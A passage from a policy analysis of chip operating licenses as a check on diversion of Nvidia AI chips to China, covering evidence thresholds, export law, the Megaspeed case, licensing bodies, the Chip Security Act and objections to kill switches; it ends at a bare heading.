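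Journalists and private researchers sometimes find violations that governments miss, but the discovery can come late. The research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei AI chip appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Lawfare. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported it to US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. That case involved making chips for a restricted company rather than diverting finished Nvidia chips.

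Press investigations of diversion tend to identify companies, routes and approximate quantities. Their sources may be anonymous, and a reporter who sees servers for sale in Shenzhen may be unable to tell which export order they came from. An issuer could use a press report to choose whom to inspect, but could rarely get device IDs from it.

### From servers to device IDs

Suppose investigators establish that a company diverted a particular order of servers. The issuer would then have to link several records:

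1. The seller's shipping record gives the serial numbers of the servers in the order.
2. The server maker's assembly record gives the serial numbers of the chips inside each server.
3. The chipmaker's production record gives the device ID that belongs to each chip's serial number.

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs. If all 2,107 servers in the Super Micro audit were of that type, the real ones would have contained 16,856 chips, each with its own device ID. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of chip serial numbers and owners, which could make matching those IDs much quicker. They acknowledge that foreign resellers and governments might not help keep it current after the first sale.

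Repairs make the assembly record inaccurate if nobody updates it. At the 0.45% replacement rate, technicians would swap about 76 of those 16,856 chips in a year. With an outdated record, the issuer would list the removed chips and miss their replacements. Some of the removed chips might by then have been repaired and put to use by another customer, and the issuer would wrongly stop them.

Relabeling can prevent an inspector from matching goods to a shipping record by sight. Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. The new label would not change the device ID inside the chip, however, and the original seller's records would still show which chips it had supplied. The issuer could therefore use those records to identify the chips without seeing the relabeled goods.

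Often only part of an order is diverted. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reports. At eight chips per server, that is 592 of 1,040 chips. If the records did not show which 74 servers went to China, revoking the licenses for the whole order would also stop the 448 chips in the other 56 servers.

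The issuer could start with a list of all 1,040 device IDs and ask the owner to produce the chips it still had. Inspectors would switch those chips on at the approved site and remove from the list each one that correctly signed a challenge. The owner might account for others with repair or disposal records, which the inspectors would need to verify. The remaining chips would be missing and unexplained, and the issuer could list them without knowing whether they were in Shenzhen, in another country or still packed in a box.

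## How strong the evidence should be

An issuer with a list of missing chips still has to decide whether the evidence justifies stopping them. It could mistakenly stop a lawful chip or leave a diverted one running. The published proposals do not specify how sure the issuer should be before stopping a chip.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose an issuer licenses 1,000,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. A test catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

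- diverted chips flagged = 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
- lawful chips flagged = 1% of 990,000 = 9,900
- diverted share of all flagged chips = 9,500 ÷ 19,400 ≈ 49%

A flagged chip is slightly more likely to be lawful than diverted because, although the false-alarm rate is low, lawful chips outnumber diverted ones 99 to 1.

A second test of the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag 9,025 of the 9,500 diverted chips again, but only 99 of the 9,900 lawful ones, so about 99% of the chips that fail both tests would be diverted. However, 975 diverted chips would pass at least one test, up from 500 with the first test alone.

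In practice, tests at one site often share causes of error. If a congested network delays a chip's answer to one location check, it will probably delay the answer to the next. An outdated inventory could mislead both an inspector and an auditor who compares it with sales records. If the second test also flags half of the 9,900 lawful chips that the first test wrongly flagged, only 65% of the chips that fail both tests are diverted.

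The result also depends on how common diversion was to begin with:

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted share after one failed test | After two, independent errors | After two, half the false alarms repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 90% | 15% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% | 65% |
| 3% | 75% | 99.6% | 85% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% | 95% |

Nobody knows which row would fit a future license scheme, and the answer would differ between owners. A large cloud company with its own buildings might belong in the top row, and a new reseller with no data center in the bottom one. Investigators who test a company because of a credible tip also start from a higher share than an issuer that screens every company.

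Shared causes can also hide diversion. If two tests each miss 500 of the 10,000 diverted chips, both will miss only about 25 if the tests are independent, but all 500 if any trick that beats the first also beats the second. In the Super Micro case, some of the same replica servers were allegedly used in both the company audit and the government inspection, so a second count of boxes would have added little. The same trick would have been less likely to work against an attestation check or a check of another country's customs records.

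### The decision threshold

The issuer can set a threshold by comparing L<sub>wrong</sub>, the loss from stopping a lawful chip, with L<sub>miss</sub>, the loss from letting a diverted one run. Let p be the probability that someone has diverted the chip.

- expected loss from refusing = (1 − p) × L<sub>wrong</sub>
- expected loss from renewing = p × L<sub>miss</sub>

Refusing is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when:

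p > L<sub>wrong</sub> ÷ (L<sub>wrong</sub> + L<sub>miss</sub>)

If stopping a lawful chip is as bad as missing a diverted one, the threshold for revoking a license is a 50% probability that the chip was diverted. If stopping a lawful chip is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

The loss to a lawful owner is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a chip earns $50 a day, or about $2 an hour. The harm from a diverted chip is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who has the chip and what they do with it. If the issuer values that harm at $100 a day, the threshold is 50 ÷ (50 + 100), or 33%. At $10 a day it would be 83%, and at $500 a day 9%.

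Much of the disagreement about how strong the evidence should be is probably disagreement about how much harm a diverted chip would do. US rules on sales to China are stricter for the B200 than for the H200, which suggests that the government considers a diverted B200 more harmful. An issuer could reasonably act on weaker evidence of diversion for B200s than for H200s.

### Why a hold needs less evidence

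The length of a stop does not by itself change the threshold, even though a hold lasts days and a permanent refusal lasts for the rest of a chip's working life. Over a week, a wrongful stop costs $350 and a missed diversion costs $700. Over three years, they cost $54,750 and $109,500. The missed diversion costs twice as much in both cases, so the formula gives a threshold of 33% for both.

The thresholds differ because the issuer can use a hold to find out more. Suppose an inspection costs $100 per chip, takes a week and settles the question. If the chip is diverted, a hold stops it just as soon as a permanent refusal would, and the issuer has spent an extra $100. If the chip is lawful, the hold costs its owner $350 instead of $54,750. Skipping the inspection makes sense only if:

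(1 − p) × ($54,750 − $350) < $100

Going straight to a permanent refusal requires p to be above 99.8%, so an issuer should almost never do it while a cheap and decisive check is available.

If the inspection is inconclusive, the issuer must make a final choice on the evidence it has. A wrongful permanent refusal does more damage than the lost income, because the owner may default on loans or lose customers, and other buyers may avoid chips that an issuer can stop by mistake. If the total damage is ten times the lost income, the threshold becomes 547,500 ÷ 657,000, or 83%. A short hold causes less of this damage because the owner can use the chips again afterward.

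The issuer can also impose a hold by renewing the chip's license one day at a time while it checks the facts. A lawful chip then keeps running without interruption, and a diverted one has at most a day left when the issuer decides. Daily renewals would not suit every design. In Petrie's 2024 version, for example, a chip with 20 spare fuses would use them all in 20 days.

### Matching the response to the evidence

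These thresholds suggest escalating the response in steps as the evidence gets stronger. The steps at 33%, 83% and 99.8% follow from the invented losses above, while the step at 10% is a judgment about when asking the owner a question is no longer enough.

| Probability of diversion | Evidence that might reach it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | One weak sign, such as a batch of early renewal requests | Renew as usual and ask the owner to explain |
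| 10% to 33% | No good explanation, or a failed location check at a low-risk site | Renew one day at a time and run a different kind of check |
| 33% to 83% | A blocked inspection, or two signs with no obvious shared cause | Stop renewing for up to 14 days and inspect |
| Over 83%, with no useful checks left | Chips missing from a full inventory, with no repair or disposal records | Refuse renewal, but reverse the decision if the chips turn up |
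| Over 99.8% | Officials seize a chip in a forbidden place and attestation confirms its device ID | Refuse renewal at once |

In the million-chip example, a chip that fails a single test has a 49% chance of having been diverted, which is enough for a hold. The issuer would stop 9,900 lawful chips for up to two weeks to catch 9,500 diverted ones. Under the formula, the issuer should do this if a diverted chip does twice as much harm each day as idling a lawful one. At a company where only 0.1% of chips are diverted, the chance after the same failed test would be 9%, and the issuer would just ask questions.

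The probability must be that a particular chip was diverted, not that its owner smuggled chips. In the Taiwanese case, if 74 of the 130 servers entered China as alleged and nobody knows which, each server has a 57% chance of being one of them. This would justify a hold on the whole order and an inspection to find the other 56 servers, but not a permanent refusal for all 130, even if the issuer were certain that the company had smuggled.

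A hold needs a time limit so that it doesn't become a permanent refusal that the issuer never had to justify. After 14 days, the issuer should restore normal renewals, move the chips to another step, or give specific reasons for one extension.

### Thresholds in export law

US export law already requires different amounts of evidence for different measures. None of its standards is a percentage, and most apply to future transactions rather than to equipment someone already owns.

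The Unverified List, in section 744.15 of the EAR, has the lowest threshold. BIS can list a foreign company when, for reasons outside the US government's control, it cannot satisfactorily complete an end-use check, such as a visit after delivery, and so cannot confirm that the company is a legitimate and reliable recipient. BIS does not have to show that the company did anything wrong. The company might be evasive, or its government might not let inspectors in.

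Under a BIS policy memorandum of October 2022, if a foreign government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would start moving the company to the stricter Entity List. Over those 120 days, a chip's weekly license would come up for renewal about 17 times, so an issuer that waited for this process would need an interim response.

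Section 744.11 lets the government add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The activities need not be illegal. One of the section's examples is preventing an end-use check by refusing it, giving false information, or delaying it so much that it becomes useless.

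The existing measure closest to a hold is the temporary denial order, an emergency measure. Under section 766.24, BIS must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent" violation. "Imminent" can mean soon or likely, and BIS can show it by pointing to past conduct that was deliberate, covert or likely to recur. An official can issue the order without hearing the other side first, but it lasts at most 180 days unless renewed.

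"Knowledge" refers to what an exporter or other party knew, not how much BIS must prove. The definition in section 772.1 covers both positive knowledge and "awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and BIS can infer awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. The EAR forbid people to service an item when they know it was exported illegally. If signing an operating license counts as servicing a chip, which is untested, a chipmaker that became aware of a high probability of diversion might break the law by renewing the license.

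To impose a civil penalty after a contested hearing, BIS must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it more likely than not occurred. BIS generally does not have to prove that the exporter knew about it. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully.

Permanently refusing to renew a license should require more evidence than the Unverified List does, but less than a criminal conviction does. Criminal proof would be excessive because a refusal does not punish anyone, and the chips would often wear out before a trial ended. But the Unverified List mainly makes future shipments harder, while a refusal disables equipment that the owner has already paid for. The list's low threshold might justify daily renewals or a hold, but not a permanent refusal.

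### When the law is in doubt

Better evidence about a chip does not help when the uncertainty is about the law. The Malaysian operator that sells H100s in place to a Shenzhen company's local subsidiary might do so openly, under a signed contract that names the parent company. The issuer would know what happened but would still need to know whether the sale required an export license.

Whether BIS's 2023 requirement applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies was disputed until at least May 2026, when BIS published guidance on them. BIS maintained that the requirement had applied all along, but the guidance was only the agency's reading of its regulation. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), US courts defer to such a reading only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable.

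The issuer can include legal doubt in the calculation. If it is 95% sure that the buyer's parent is in Shenzhen and 60% sure that the sale needed a license, the probability of diversion is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Proving that the parent is in Shenzhen would only raise it to 60%. That is enough for a hold under the ladder, but a hold would be pointless because inspecting the chips cannot show whether the sale needed a license.

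Legal mistakes also affect many owners at once. An issuer that misread the rule would stop chips at every subsidiary that bought them in the same way, whereas a faulty location check might stop one data center. The issuer should ask BIS for a written opinion before refusing a license to any of these subsidiaries, and it should treat openly declared sales differently from hidden ones.

The date of a sale also matters, because a buyer who went ahead after the guidance had clear notice of BIS's position, while an earlier buyer might honestly have believed that no license was needed. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that, according to Morrison Foerster, restored earlier license requirements for countries including China. Sales after that rule should be easier to judge, but chips sold while the requirements were in doubt could stay in use for years.

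### Who should have to prove what

An issuer could require owners to prove where their chips are before each renewal, or it could renew by default and refuse only when it can prove diversion.

The owner usually knows more than the issuer about where the chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* presents location verification as a low-cost way for owners to show that they still have their chips and are complying with export controls. If the issuer has to prove diversion, someone with smuggled chips can disconnect them from location checks, ignore questions and keep getting licenses. Companies that apply for an export license already have to satisfy BIS before they can ship.

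But many honest owners would sometimes fail to provide proof. Suppose that in a given week 2% of lawful chips cannot pass a location check because of network faults, repairs or security rules that keep a site offline. In the million-chip example, that is 19,800 lawful chips. If 95% of the diverted chips also fail, they add 9,500, so only 32% of the chips the issuer stops had been diverted. Proof of location also does not show who owns a chip, and a company cannot easily prove that it has no hidden parent in China.

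Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on what a renewal is. If each renewal is a new permission, it seems natural for the applicant to make the case, but with weekly licenses an owner would have to do so about 260 times in five years for the same equipment. If a renewal only lets owners keep using property they bought lawfully, the party that wants to stop that use should have to give the reasons.

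An issuer that bears the whole burden of proof will struggle when the evidence is abroad, as it often is. Singapore's police, investigating companies that sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, needed foreign records to learn whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Super Micro, which supplied servers, gave the police limited cooperation. They first asked the US authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and had received little by November 2026. After 21 months, a long time relative to the life of an AI chip, some of the investigations were still open.

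Dividing the burden of proof between owners and the issuer seems better than placing it all on one side. Owners would provide routine evidence, such as location checks and answers to questions, and an owner who failed to do so would face daily renewals or a hold. The issuer would have to prove diversion before permanently refusing renewal. Export law divides the burden similarly. A failed check can put a company on the Unverified List, but BIS must prove a violation to impose a penalty.

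A hold would also make an owner's silence stronger evidence of diversion. A lawful owner of 2,000 idle chips loses $100,000 a day at the assumed rate, so it has a strong reason to let inspectors in. If the owner still refuses after two weeks, diversion is considerably more likely than it seemed on the first day. Before drawing that conclusion, the issuer should consider other explanations, such as a local law that forbids the visit.

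### Testing the ladder on Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that obtained large numbers of Nvidia chips. US prosecutors now link it to alleged smuggling, but no court has found that it diverted any chips. Its chips did not need operating licenses, so the ladder can only show what an issuer might have done with the evidence available at each stage.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The departments did not describe the activity. On that evidence, an issuer might have questioned the company and perhaps moved it to daily license renewals.

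In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened an investigation into possible false declarations by several companies, including Megaspeed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says no other country had requested it. Around the end of that month, a US server maker's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed, according to the later indictment, as reported in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Three organizations now had concerns, but a license issuer should not have counted these as three independent pieces of evidence, because all three might have relied on the same purchase documents.

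In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that Megaspeed had kept some equipment in boxes and resisted when Nvidia wanted to examine certain units, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). BIS carried out a voluntary check at Megaspeed on June 24. The two governments have disclosed the visit but not its result.

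Resistance to an inspection can be strong evidence of diversion, though nobody has measured how strong. Suppose 60% of diverters would resist and 3% of lawful owners would. Resistance is then 20 times as likely from a diverter. If the issuer had put the probability of diversion at 10% beforehand, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. That would call for a hold and a prompt inspection with the boxes open.

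A hold on the boxed chips would have been especially easy to justify. A chip that really is in a box does not need an operating license, so refusing to renew its license barely harms the owner. L<sub>wrong</sub> is therefore close to zero, and so is the threshold. If the boxes contained replicas and the real chips were running in China, the hold would have stopped those chips when their licenses ran out.

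Later evidence was mixed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Malaysian trade records showed that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped sales. That same month, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in the right place. But Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

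The imports cast doubt on how well Nvidia's ban worked, but they do not show that the chips left Malaysia. The two operators' statements are stronger evidence against Nvidia's inventory, and an issuer should have sent its own inspectors in response instead of accepting another count by the seller. The issuer would also have needed better records, because Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. A list of device IDs based on that count could have left out tens of thousands of chips.

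In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses relating to the declarations. That conclusion concerned one person under Singapore law and did not establish that the servers had stayed in Malaysia. As of November 12, the police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

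Huang told senators on December 3, 2026, that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, as CBS News reported. An issuer could give his opinion some weight, since Nvidia had dealt with Megaspeed and checked some of its equipment. But Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the answer, and Huang's opinion could not replace an inventory.

Five days later, prosecutors in New York announced new charges in the Super Micro case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shuwei "Sam" Shao conspired with Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and others to divert servers to China, including for Megaspeed and its customers. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement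 has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. The charges are against three individuals and do not allege direct involvement by Nvidia or Huang.

The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial and that Shao and Chang are at large. EconoTimes reports that Willy Sun's plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. His account could provide evidence independent of inspections and company inventories, although he may hope that cooperating will shorten his sentence.

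An indictment requires only probable cause, a lower standard than the preponderance of the evidence needed for a civil penalty. An indictment would justify a hold on chips that sales records connect to the alleged shipments, but not a permanent refusal for every chip Megaspeed bought. A hold on chips registered to Megaspeed might also miss many of the important ones. Inquisitr reports an allegation that Liaw asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips registered under another company's name.

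## Who could order a refusal

Petrie leaves open who should issue licenses but argues that it should probably not be the chipmaker. The other three candidates are BIS, a separate body set up for the purpose, and a group whose members sign licenses jointly.

### The chipmaker

Nvidia could probably stop its own chips faster than anyone else, because it knows their device IDs, can check their attestation reports and already runs servers that could deliver licenses. Sellers of other equipment have acted without waiting for a government. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken about $5 million worth of machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the thieves found it had been locked remotely.

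Petrie objects that a chipmaker has a conflict of interest, because denying licenses could bring it bad publicity. The chipmaker could also lose sales. The conflict might instead make a chipmaker too strict, since Nvidia needs BIS's approval for many exports.

Foreign governments have influence over chipmakers too. Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress that the company had agreed to "non-public" conditions with Chinese regulators to win approval for a key deal, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026). Those conditions may have nothing to do with diversion, but a company that has to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments is badly placed to decide whether a Chinese buyer's chips should stop working.

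Petrie would still let chipmakers distribute licenses that a regulator has approved. A distributor has much less power than a signer, because it cannot make a valid license without the regulator's private key. If the distributor failed to deliver a license, the owner could get it directly from the regulator.

The chipmaker would still have some control over the decision because it signs the firmware, and could release a version that accepts someone else's licenses or skips the check. Petrie warns that a single employee might do this secretly, and recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to chipmakers review the design. They would also need to review every later firmware release.

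### BIS or a separate body

BIS has the export license files, the investigators and the legal powers. Its main weakness as a license issuer is that it carries out US policy toward China, and that policy can change quickly. In April 2025, for example, the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow them again. A data center owner in Malaysia might reasonably fear losing its licenses in a trade dispute. BIS would also be judging suspicions that its own agents had raised, although it could assign different staff to investigate and to judge.

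A separate body would be further removed from trade policy and chip sales. The US securities industry has a similar body, FINRA, a private organization that can bar stockbrokers from working, subject to review by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A body for AI chips could fund itself through license fees, but it would depend on BIS for intelligence and for inspections abroad.

A private license issuer would need a legal basis. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy program because a federal agency kept the final say. A private license issuer would have the strongest legal basis if BIS could overrule it, but that would make it less independent. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by creating a new public agency.

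### Two signatures out of three

Joint signing would make a stolen key less useful, and it would also change how often the licensing decision is wrong. Petrie suggests that a license might need signatures from only some of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds.

Suppose there are three signers and a chip needs any two signatures to keep running. Each signer wrongly refuses 5% of the lawful chips that come up for a decision and wrongly renews 20% of the diverted ones. If their errors are independent and each has error rate e, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

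3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

- lawful chips wrongly stopped = 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%
- diverted chips wrongly renewed = 3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³ ≈ 10%

Compared with a single signer, wrongful refusals fall from 50 in every 1,000 lawful chips to about 7, and wrongful renewals fall from 200 in every 1,000 diverted chips to 104. Other signing rules reduce one error and increase the other. The last column of the table assumes that each signer is offline 1% of the time:

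| Signatures needed | Lawful chips wrongly stopped | Diverted chips wrongly renewed | Too few signers online |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 49% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10% | 0.03% |
| All three | 14% | 0.8% | 3% |
| BIS and one of two others | 5.2% | 7.2% | 1% |

These gains shrink if the signers rely on the same records. If half of each signer's errors come from a cause that misleads all three, such as an outdated inventory, two-of-three signing wrongly stops 2.7% of lawful chips and wrongly renews 13% of diverted ones.

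A biased signer does more damage. If Nvidia were one of the three signers and signed every request, a diverted chip would need only one more signature, and 36% of diverted chips would get it. Fewer would be approved if one careful signer decided alone. A smuggler who stole one signer's key would have the same advantage until the signers replaced the key.

Two-of-three signing also makes holds harder, because one signer who suspects diversion cannot stop the other two from renewing the license. The signers could agree in advance that if any of them requests a hold, the others will also withhold their signatures for up to 14 days, after which the ordinary rule would apply. They would need to ban repeat requests without new evidence, or one signer could keep a chip idle indefinitely.

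The three might be BIS, an independent auditing body and the government of the country where the chips are. A host government might favor local companies, but including it would assure owners that the US government could not stop their chips on its own. BIS would probably object that the other two could renew licenses for chips it believes are smuggled. If BIS insisted on a veto, as in the last row, lawful owners would gain almost no protection from its mistakes.

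### Operating licenses as an export condition

BIS could probably require operating licenses for chips that need an export license. It already attaches conditions to these exports, and section 750.7 of the EAR requires the license holder to pass them on in writing to the other parties they bind. The H200 rule of January 2026 includes a condition about the hardware, which requires an independent US laboratory to confirm a chip's performance before it ships. A new condition could require exporters to ship only chips that halt without an operating license.

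The laboratory test ends before export, while an operating license would control the chip for years afterward. Running a chip is not an export or a transfer under the 2018 statute, so BIS would have to attach the license requirement to an export or transfer, as it did in its November rule on remote access. An owner could object that BIS was using an export license to regulate everything done with the chip afterward. BIS could answer that export licenses have long limited who may use an item and for what, and that the buyer accepted the condition before the sale.

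BIS seems to have the better argument, but no court has considered it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means and do not have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading, so clear authority from Congress would be safer.

A condition on export licenses would also miss chips sold inside the United States, which need no export license. If only exported chips had the check, smugglers would prefer to buy chips sold domestically and ship them out secretly. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to put the check in every chip it makes, either voluntarily or because Congress required it.

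### Chips already sold

BIS has less power over chips that owners already have. Section 750.8 of the EAR lets it revise, suspend or revoke an export license without notice, but many chips left the United States without a license. Even where a license exists, a foreign owner with no plans to buy more chips could ignore a new condition.

Petrie's idea of using future purchases as leverage became more practical in November 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. If a Malaysian company with 2,000 older chips applied to import 1,000 new ones, BIS could approve the sale on condition that all 3,000 had the license check.

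BIS might also try to allow only firmware and driver updates that include the license check, since Nvidia's updates are US exports too. This approach is untested, and owners could avoid the check by keeping their old software.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act comes closest to giving BIS clear authority over features built into chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

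The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, to include software, firmware, hardware, physical measures and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman points out that inspections are only one of about four options, that the Commerce Department chooses among them, and that "periodic" visits need not be random. The other options include company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

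An operating license is a firmware or hardware security mechanism, so it could fit the first part of the definition. But the act's main requirement is that, within a year, exported chips have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern". An operating license stops a chip without verifying where it is. At most, BIS could argue that license requests help with verification.

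The word "destinations" in the requirement suggests that the act is about chips that move, so it might not cover chips sold to a Shenzhen company's Malaysian subsidiary without being moved. The mechanism must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Petrie estimated that a firmware prototype would take about three months to develop and a sturdier version six. Unless someone builds one first, BIS would struggle to call operating licenses feasible on that day.

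The requirement neither authorizes nor forbids BIS to disable chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, as saying that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". That describes tracking, and a court might hesitate to read a law about locating chips as authority to disable them.

Earlier drafts came closer to covering an operating license. The May 2025 bill, in the copy on congress.wiki, told the Commerce Secretary to study further mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect the unauthorized use" of chips. If the Secretary identified any, the department would develop requirements for building them into chips. The study was also to cover ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. An operating license would fit both descriptions.

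The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* narrowed the study to improvements that would "prevent, hinder, and detect" diversion. It also appears to replace new requirements with incentives. An operating license could still qualify, because smugglers have less reason to divert chips that will soon stop working. However, the Secretary would apparently have to encourage chipmakers to adopt it rather than order them to.

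The duty to report diversion could be more useful to a license issuer than the study. An August 2025 version of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2025) puts this duty on anyone licensed or otherwise authorized to export the chips. Under the original bill, they would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. A report about the wrong user could reveal that a chip had been sold without being moved. But the report would go to BIS, and the duty does not cover what should then happen to the chip.

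Chipmakers have questioned whether even tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, Newsroom America reports. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account concerns tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could deliver secure operating licenses.

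The act was close to passage in early December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, Faisal reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. But Senator Ruben Gallego said that one of the three chip bills, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Chip Security Act remains a proposal until Congress passes the defense bill and the president signs it, and its final wording could differ from these drafts.

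### Objections to an off switch

In an August 2025 statement against kill switches, Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip as a warning. The National Security Agency designed this encryption chip in the early 1990s with built-in access for the government. The researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Nvidia concludes that deliberate weaknesses in hardware put everyone at risk. It also rejects comparisons between kill switches and features that find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those features.

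Supporters of operating licenses can reply that refusing a chip by letting its license expire needs no remote access, since the issuer never has to connect to the chip or see its data. This answers the charge of a backdoor fairly well, although the issuer would still collect device IDs and perhaps attestation reports. It does not answer the objection about choice, because the check has to be compulsory to stop an owner from switching it off and diverting the chip.

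China has objected as a buyer. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and US experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing has since opposed the Chip Security Act and its two companion bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

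A buyer could at least read the terms of an operating license before paying, but that is unlikely to satisfy Beijing, because the US could still stop Chinese data centers. If Chinese companies refused to buy such chips, the license requirement would work much like an export ban. Americans who want to keep these chips out of China might welcome that, while those who want Chinese companies to keep depending on US technology would consider it a serious drawback.

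Nvidia also calls kill switches a gift to hackers. This objection is stronger against a shutdown command than against an expiring license. A thief with the key for shutdown commands could turn off lawful chips around the world, whereas a stolen license key would mainly let the thief make extra licenses, which keep chips running. To stop lawful chips under a licensing system, an attacker would have to block license delivery or destroy every copy of the key, and owners would usually have days to respond.

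Petrie's 2024 design seems to leave one way for an attacker with a stolen license key to stop chips. If the attacker forged a license with the highest possible ID and got a chip to use it, the chip would then reject all genuine licenses because their IDs would be too low. A rule against large jumps in the ID should prevent this.

The chipmaker's firmware key is a more dangerous target, because its holder could write firmware that disables chips or removes the license check. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine. Chips that check for signed firmware already face this risk, even without operating licenses, but a license check would give smugglers a new reason to try to steal the key.

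The hardest objection to answer is the loss of foreign trust. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European politicians worried that Washington could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold them. The Pentagon said the jets had no kill switch. US officials could not say the same about chips that need operating licenses, and some buyers might turn to Huawei or develop their own chips.

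Owners also have reason to worry that the issuer's power would grow. Petrie notes that regulators could delay licenses more broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system. A company that accepted operating licenses to prevent smuggling could then lose the use of its chips without having diverted any. The law could allow refusals only for diversion, and a host government with one of three keys could help enforce that limit, but a US veto would remove most of this protection.

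Buyers might accept the risk if they got something in return. Petrie suggests operating licenses could let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A Malaysian company waiting for an export license might agree to weekly renewals if BIS then approved its order sooner. A buyer in a country where no export license is needed would get nothing for taking the same risk.

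## Revocation lists

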